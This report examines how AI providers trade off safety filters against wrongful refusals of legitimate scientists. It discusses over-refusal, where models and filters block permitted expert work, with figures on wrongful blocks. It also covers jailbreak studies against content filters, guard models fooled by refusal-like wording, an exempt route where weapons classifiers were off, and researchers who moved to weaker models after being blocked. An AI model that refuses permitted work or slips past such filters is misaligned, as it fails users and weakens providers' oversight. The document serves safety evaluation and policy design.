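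OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor both at completing unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. This and SecureBio's finding that wrongful blocks in biology rose can both be true, because SecureBio tested one field with all the safeguards on and counted evasive answers as refusals. An answer that leaves out the requested detail could count as a safe completion in OpenAI's test and a wrongful block in SecureBio's.

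Anthropic has chosen a different compromise for its strongest models. A toxicologist whose question falls back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 may get every detail the weaker model can supply, but not the stronger model's skill. That may suit someone who needs one exact figure, but a strong model that leaves a few things out may be more useful for working through a hard problem.

### Answers that look like refusals

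Many of the nine guard models tested in *When Refusal Looks Safe* could wrongly treat refusal language as a sign of safety. Smaller models were generally more prone to this error than larger ones from the same family. Two guards whose training data included a wider variety of safe answers, such as warnings and offers of other help, rarely made it.

The researchers also tried a fix that needed no retraining. They switched off the small share of each guard's internal components most associated with the mistake. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, while accuracy on unaltered answers barely changed. The tests used standard benchmarks, so the rates in real use could differ.

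This weakness could matter more as models are trained to limit their answers. A safe completion often declines part of a request and helps with the rest, so guards will have to check more answers that mix refusal with information. If the model reveals too much, its polite opening might help the answer get past the guard. Nobody has tested this combination directly, but a team could include mixed answers in the sample that its experts label.

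### Testing the complete system

Many published attack success rates were measured on models without the filters a provider would normally add. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten existing attack methods on seven models and checked whether six filters would have stopped them. They counted an attack as passing a filter only if the filter flagged neither the request nor the answer, except for one filter that checks only requests.

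Filters blocked most attempts by one method that succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to the open model Mistral 7B. Only 28% of its attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter, 8% passed Llama Guard, and 1% passed o3, which the researchers used as a filter. Some of the attempts that passed may also have drawn useless answers, so the success rate against the model combined with each filter could be even lower.

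Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because one of the six flagged everything. They also tested the filters on 417 plainly worded harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics. The last column gives Youden's J, the share of these harmful requests that a filter flagged minus the share of harmless ones it flagged.

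| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.90 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 0.85 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0.85 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.72 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.41 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0 |

PromptGuard stopped almost every attack in the study because it stopped almost every request, including harmless ones. o3 and Llama Guard are better evidence for filters, since they caught most attacks and still let most harmless requests through. Even they would be a nuisance for some users, because many of the harmless requests that filters flagged were about history or other sensitive subjects and contained alarming words. o3 also took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per sample, while Llama Guard took a small fraction of a second.

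These results should change how we read the earlier studies of academic wording. Yadav and colleagues reported that dense jargon got past OpenAI's moderation filter, but in Xin and colleagues' test, that filter missed 23% of undisguised harmful requests. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that jargon is especially hard to detect, and a different filter might have done much better. The 55% from Galisai and colleagues' benchmark is harder to discount, because they sent their requests through public interfaces, where any filters the provider had switched on could already have acted.

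A team can't work out a system's success rate by multiplying the model's rate by the filter's. Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 harmful requests, and a filter flags 160 of the 200. Multiplying the model's 50% answer rate by the filter's 20% miss rate suggests that 10% of the requests succeed. But if the filter flagged all 100 requests that the model would have refused, it caught only 60 of the 100 that the model would answer. The other 40 got through, so the real rate is 20%. The only reliable way to find this rate is to run the same requests through every layer and count the harmful answers that reach the user.

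The opposite problem affects outsiders who want to test the model alone. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators couldn't fully test Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some of their prompts and sent others to a weaker model. As a result, their scores measured a mix of models and filters. Anyone comparing two published rates needs to know which safeguards were on in each test.

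Most of the attacks in Xin and colleagues' study were also designed to fool a model, not a filter, and many were easy to spot. Those that hid their meaning better tended to get past more filters. None of the methods focused on academic style. People who know a filter is there will adapt to it, so the testing of Anthropic's classifiers by people paid to beat them is more informative about a determined attacker, though it covers only one company's system and a narrow range of harms.

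## Setting thresholds, verifying experts and reviewing accounts

Even a good filter will block more scientists than attackers when nearly everyone who asks is a scientist. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 scholarly requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The figures in the table are invented, and the last two rows assume that 90% of the legitimate requests go through a verified route with no filter.

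| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route, 1% wrongful blocks | 95 | 5 | 9,999 |
| One route, 0.1% wrongful blocks | 95 | 5 | About 1,000 |
| Verified route, with 1% wrongful blocks for everyone else | 95 | 5 | About 1,000 |
| The same, but 20 harmful requests come from verified users | 76 | 24 | About 1,000 |

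At a 1% wrongful-block rate, the filter stops about 105 legitimate requests for every harmful one. If staff spent 15 minutes checking each stopped request, they would need about 2,500 hours, almost all of it spent on legitimate requests. At a 0.1% rate, they would need about 270 hours.

The second row assumes a better filter. If the provider instead loosened the old one and it caught only 85 harmful requests, it would miss 10 more but wrongly block about 9,000 fewer, or 900 fewer for each additional miss. That trade-off might be easy to accept for requests about defamation and terrible for requests about pandemic viruses, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each field. No test can determine how many avoided wrongful blocks would justify one more missed request, and Anthropic made its own judgement when it blocked nearly all biology questions at the Fable 5 launch.

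Verified access reduces wrongful blocks as much as the better filter does, without any change to the filter. But it helps only people who can get verified. Everyone else still faces a 1% chance of a wrongful block on each request, and all of the remaining 1,000 wrongful blocks affect them.

In the last row, where 20 of the 100 harmful requests come from people who pass verification, the provider misses 24 instead of 5. Requests on the verified route are still much less likely to be harmful, at about one in 45,000 compared with one in 1,250 on the ordinary route. But the 20 could matter more than the other 80, because someone with a real laboratory is better placed than an amateur to use a dangerous answer.

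A provider could keep a lenient filter for verified users instead of removing filtering completely. If the lenient filter caught half of their harmful requests and wrongly blocked 0.1% of the rest, the provider would miss 14 harmful requests instead of 24. The total number of wrongful blocks would rise to about 1,900, still less than a fifth of the original number.

### What the programmes check and unlock

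OpenAI and Anthropic both have verified-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology. The cybersecurity programmes are Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI's Daybreak, which has two. OpenAI describes its biology programmes in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic's biology programme gives access to its Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

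| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a security flaw is real |
| Anthropic cyber, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them |
| Anthropic cyber, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
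| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on stronger models, and access to specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | General models for legitimate biology |
| OpenAI Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Everyday work such as analysing data and interpreting protocols |
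| OpenAI Rosalind Research | Organisations, after further review | Frontier biology, with stronger models |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification | Vetted life scientists | Mythos models for biology |

Anthropic asks individuals applying to its cyber programme for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details and describe their security work. The Red Team tier requires much more, including background checks and evidence of real testing, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier job. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier.

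Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks individuals' government IDs. Individual members of Daybreak need a physical security key as well, and OpenAI withdraws access if they stop using one. The key helps protect verified accounts, which are worth stealing because a thief would gain the trust their owners had earned.

For biology access, OpenAI asks for proof of the applicant's identity, employer and authority to apply, and it considers whether the research fits the institution's mission. Its terms call for controls against insider misuse and a named person to oversee access, and they require the organisation to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These rules address the problem in the last row of the first table, since the initial check can't catch a trusted employee who later does something dangerous. OpenAI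 acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its cyber checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Verification doesn't always reduce the safeguards on the model an expert wants to use. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Daybreak Red. By contrast, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards were triggered. A virologist using Fable could lose far more performance than this, because the test covers science in general.

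Anthropic's cyber rules prohibit extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier, along with any request whose sender states a malicious aim. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) gets the same treatment as any other user when asking about a biological virus. OpenAI limits biology customers to the uses it has approved. It also monitors its Discovery tier more strictly than its Research tier, presumably because it has vetted the Research users more thoroughly.

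### Who is left out

Independent biologists have the fewest options. An individual bug hunter can apply for the lowest cyber tier at either company, but OpenAI's biology programmes take applications only from institutions. This partly makes sense, because dangerous biology usually requires a laboratory, and people who work in one usually have an employer who can answer for them, whereas a person with a laptop can do valuable security work alone. But the restriction still excludes retired scientists, people between jobs and anyone who does computational biology at home.

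Students depend on someone senior for access. At an American university without an OpenAI enterprise agreement, the head of a laboratory or a designated lead has to apply for GPT-Rosalind, and a university email address isn't enough. OpenAI's approved uses for its general models include science education under an institution's supervision, so a well-organised department could get access for its classes. A student whose supervisor has no interest in AI probably has no way to get it. For cyber work, OpenAI turns away applicants under 18.

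Access also depends on where a researcher works. The academic route to GPT-Rosalind is open only to American universities, so a laboratory elsewhere needs an enterprise or business agreement with OpenAI. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic doesn't serve some countries. These restrictions lend some support to a researcher's complaint on OpenAI's forum that verified access would favour major research centres over scientists in Brazil.

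Free access to a model doesn't necessarily include access to its restricted abilities. In August 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, who had to join through the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution. Those working in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models while the company built a separate programme for Mythos with the US government and enrolled the first participants. Anthropic has since invited life scientists to apply, but its Mythos 5.2 page doesn't list the criteria, so biologists can't tell from it whether applying is worthwhile.

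Because of these gaps, verified access can't make up for a poor filter for unverified users. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

### Why a credential counts for more than a typed claim

Anyone can type "I am a toxicologist", and if 90% of experts and 90% of attackers would do so, the claim doesn't help the provider tell the two groups apart.

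In the worked example, 90% of the legitimate requests came from verified users, but only 20% of the harmful ones did. Verification therefore reduces the odds that a request is harmful by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). This is helpful but far from proof. The real figure could be much higher or lower, depending mainly on how hard the check is to fool, which providers have good reason not to publish.

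A credential has other advantages. Someone outside the conversation has checked it, and the holder can lose it. It also applies to the whole account, so scientists don't have to explain who they are in every message and risk the extra refusals that the cyber-defence students met when they said they had permission. AppSec Santa (2026) published a description by a security researcher of being blocked in the morning and approved through Anthropic's programme that afternoon, once the system could identify them.

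A passport shows who someone is and a contract shows where they work, but no credential can establish the purpose of a particular request. A virologist with excellent credentials, for example, could be working for a weapons programme.

### What an account's history adds

Reviewers can learn some of what a credential leaves out by looking at an account's full history. In the first row of the table, a flagged request has slightly less than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the same account set off the filter again, and the second flag were independent evidence about the user's purpose, the chance would rise to about 47%.

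Flags on the same account usually won't be independent. A virologist who sets off a filter by mentioning viruses will set it off again tomorrow for the same reason, so ten flags may be hardly more evidence of misuse than one. Counting flags is therefore a bad way to find attackers, because it picks out legitimate researchers who work on flagged subjects every day. Reviewers need other evidence, such as whether the account's projects fit together, whom the work is for, and whether the user describes it in the same way to everyone.

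Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases in which reviewers relied on evidence like this. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. They had hidden their locations, and some had also obscured the purpose of their research. Anthropic closed the accounts but says it does "not assert that they intended harm".

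The first investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous or help scientists develop a vaccine. The reviewers were worried because the work was to take place at a military institute, although the text alone looked like civilian research. They kept investigating even though the classifier had blocked every such request, and found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

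In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept the work off its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help. But reviewers could see from the whole series of messages that the research group probably had the virus, which no single question would have revealed.

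The third case shows that account history can mislead reviewers. Someone used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses disable the immune system, and finished in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history mixed different people's work. A reviewer who treated it as one person's record could have linked an innocent customer to someone else's poxvirus work.

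In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, which can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let nearly all of this work through, as intended. Reviewers learned from the conversations that both projects belonged to state research programmes. One researcher had told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. That is suspicious, but the vagueness was aimed at the reports' readers and may have had nothing to do with getting past a safeguard.

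### Blocking people without proof of intent

Anthropic's best argument for acting on such evidence is historical. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in a programme like that could answer every question about intent honestly and still be helping to build a weapon. A provider that waited for proof of bad intent would never act against the most dangerous programmes, because the users themselves would mean no harm.

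But this argument could apply to anyone in a state-funded laboratory, including an American one, so it doesn't help identify suspicious researchers, though it does justify caution about certain subjects.

The concealment is weaker evidence than it first appears. People in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve have to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they study. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. Scientists may also obscure a project because it is unpublished, because their employer requires secrecy, or because a filter blocked them when they described it openly.

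Blocking also achieves less than it seems to. In the first case, the operator was back within days, and the service later used more permissive models for questions that Claude would have refused. Anthropic can make this kind of research slower and more expensive but can't prevent it, and it can no longer see the work of researchers who leave for another company's model. Still, blocking did reduce the help available to the bird flu researcher, who had to make do with two much weaker models.

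The amount of doubt a provider can accept should depend on what it does next. To withhold an answer, it needs to show only that the answer is too dangerous to give a stranger, which implies nothing about the person who asked. Closing an account is a heavier penalty and should require evidence that the user broke a rule. Passing findings to a government, as Anthropic did in the first case, could end a scientist's career or do worse harm, so the provider should have evidence about that particular person. Anthropic did not publish the names of the scientists, institutions or countries because it thought that identifying them could expose them to harm.

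The bans in the two toxin cases formally rested on the rule about location, which is a fair ground because a provider can check it without guessing at anyone's motives. The bans are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a scientist in a supported country who did the same research. The classifier would have let most of that scientist's work through.

Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities. The company chose the cases and runs such a programme, so its conclusion deserves some scepticism. The cases support the narrower claim that a filter can't sort this research from the text. They give weaker support for verification, because a check of identity and employer would have confirmed that these were real scientists at real institutions. Keeping them out would have required a judgement about their countries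 and institutions, which would also exclude many harmless colleagues.

### Why exempt routes need monitoring

Unlike people on a verified route, the contractors whom outside vendors hired to talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers had access with almost no checks. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the figures from the company's own August 2026 risk report.

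From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers didn't run on this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors, not Anthropic, decided whom to hire, and most of those hired could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic admits that a malicious person could probably have been hired by a vendor.

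A single setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers' blocking and their logging. Losing the logging was arguably worse. An organisation may have good reasons to let some people past a filter, since testers can't study dangerous answers if the filter removes them, but there is hardly ever a good reason not to record what the filter would have done. With logging on, staff could have noticed an odd pattern in the first week, and would also have noticed that 50,000 people were using an exemption intended for insiders.

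When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers were trying to draw out harmful answers, and 62 came from elsewhere.

The review's low count, 62 conversations in 133 million exchanges, is good evidence that blatant misuse was rare but much weaker evidence about careful misuse. The review depended on one model's reading of the users' messages, where academic language can disguise a harmful request. A contractor who asked for dangerous help in the style of a journal article would have been the hardest kind of user to find.

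A team may make the same mistake on a verified route and stop monitoring users because it trusts them. It is safer to have separate switches for blocking and logging, so that nobody can turn off both by accident. Someone should also compare the number of people using each exempt route with the number authorised to use it. Anthropic's cyber programme has a crude version of this check. If an organisation exceeds the number of users its Red Team or Specialized tier allows, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

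### Appeals

An expert might want to appeal against a blocked request, a failed application or a closed account, and the three call for different remedies.

Blocked requests are the easiest to put right because reviewers can read the text. In an email reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team asks members of the cyber programme who want to report a block to confirm first that they are using the approved account and that the work falls within their approval. They can then submit a form so that staff can review the block. The team also lists work that no appeal will unlock, such as developing ransomware. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. It warns users not to include secrets, which is sensible but may force them to leave out the detail that would prove their case.

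Failed applications are harder to contest. Anthropic lets people reapply to its cyber programme after seven days and suggests that they provide stronger evidence. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check for individual Daybreak access or explain why it failed. Secrecy makes the checks harder to fool, but it also means an honest applicant can't tell whether the problem was a blurry passport photo or something that reapplying won't fix. After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individuals, apologised, and asked them to apply again without promising approval.

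Both companies can withdraw verified access at their discretion. That may be unavoidable when they suspect misuse, but a laboratory partway through a long project needs to know whether it will have a chance to reply. A reasonable minimum would be a notice that names the rule involved and a review by someone who knows the field and took no part in the original decision. Expertise matters here because a microbiologist, for example, can often quickly see why a strange-looking experiment is routine.

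Successful appeals are more useful for finding which subjects and phrases the filter gets wrong than for estimating how many blocks are wrongful. If 50 experts appeal and reviewers side with 40, that doesn't mean 80% of all blocks are wrongful, because people with bad intentions seldom appeal, and neither do honest people who are too busy.

### Privacy

Account review works only if the provider keeps records, and the records may contain unpublished results, patients' details or a company's security flaws. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. It also requires members of its cyber programme to accept data retention, unless their organisation already has an exemption. OpenAI approves verified access and zero data retention separately.

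Anthropic is building a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on prompts and answers kept in storage that the customer controls. This should suit a hospital that can't let patient data leave its own systems. It may work less well for cases like the five biological ones, where people had to read long exchanges and connect them with other accounts. The most important detail for both privacy and safety is how much a reviewer will be able to see when the monitoring raises an alarm.

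The biological cases will make some scientists uneasy for another reason. Anthropic's staff read unpublished grant applications, and the company writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of value to those who defend against biological threats. A scientist who reads this could reasonably decide to tell Claude less, even though the claim may well be true and few people would want a provider to ignore a weapons programme. Providers can limit this effect by stating who may read a flagged conversation, for how long, and when they will tell a government about it.

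Identity checks create a privacy risk, because a store of passports and selfies is an attractive target for attackers. A provider needs to know that a check took place and what the result was, but it may not need to keep a copy of the passport.

### Retesting after each change

A change to a model, a filter, a threshold or an access rule can affect each route differently, so a team needs to rerun its paired test on every route. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. OpenAI's reduced refusals depend on the model, the Daybreak tier, the organisation's approval and a setting that users or their software must turn on. A tester who overlooks that setting will measure the ordinary safeguards and report that verification makes no difference. OpenAI advises sending a direct request to confirm that access works and notes that some changes take about 15 minutes to take effect.

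A paired test of ordinary size is too small to check thresholds as fine as those in the worked example. Even zero wrongful blocks out of 200 wouldn't rule out a true rate of 1%.

Real traffic works better for this. If experts read a random sample of 500 blocked requests, they should find about 5 harmful ones when the wrongful-block rate is 1% and about 43 when it is 0.1%, which is a clear difference. They will also learn which legitimate work the filter keeps blocking. They need to see the full conversations, which is another reason to settle the privacy rules first.

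Reading the requests that got through is impractical by comparison, because only about one in 198,000 of them is harmful in the first row of the table. To measure how many harmful requests the system misses, a team still has to run its harmful test set through the complete system. It should test from verified and exempt accounts as well as ordinary ones, because a test of the public product won't reveal a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor traffic.

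Verified access also changes the mix of requests on the ordinary route. Once 90% of legitimate scholarly requests have moved to the verified route, the harmful share of the rest rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. A filter retrained on those remaining requests could learn to treat academic language as ten times as suspicious as before, even though the students and independent researchers still using the ordinary route haven't changed how they write. A team can guard against this by keeping verified experts' requests in the training data, with their permission, and by collecting part of its legitimate test set from people who couldn't have passed verification.
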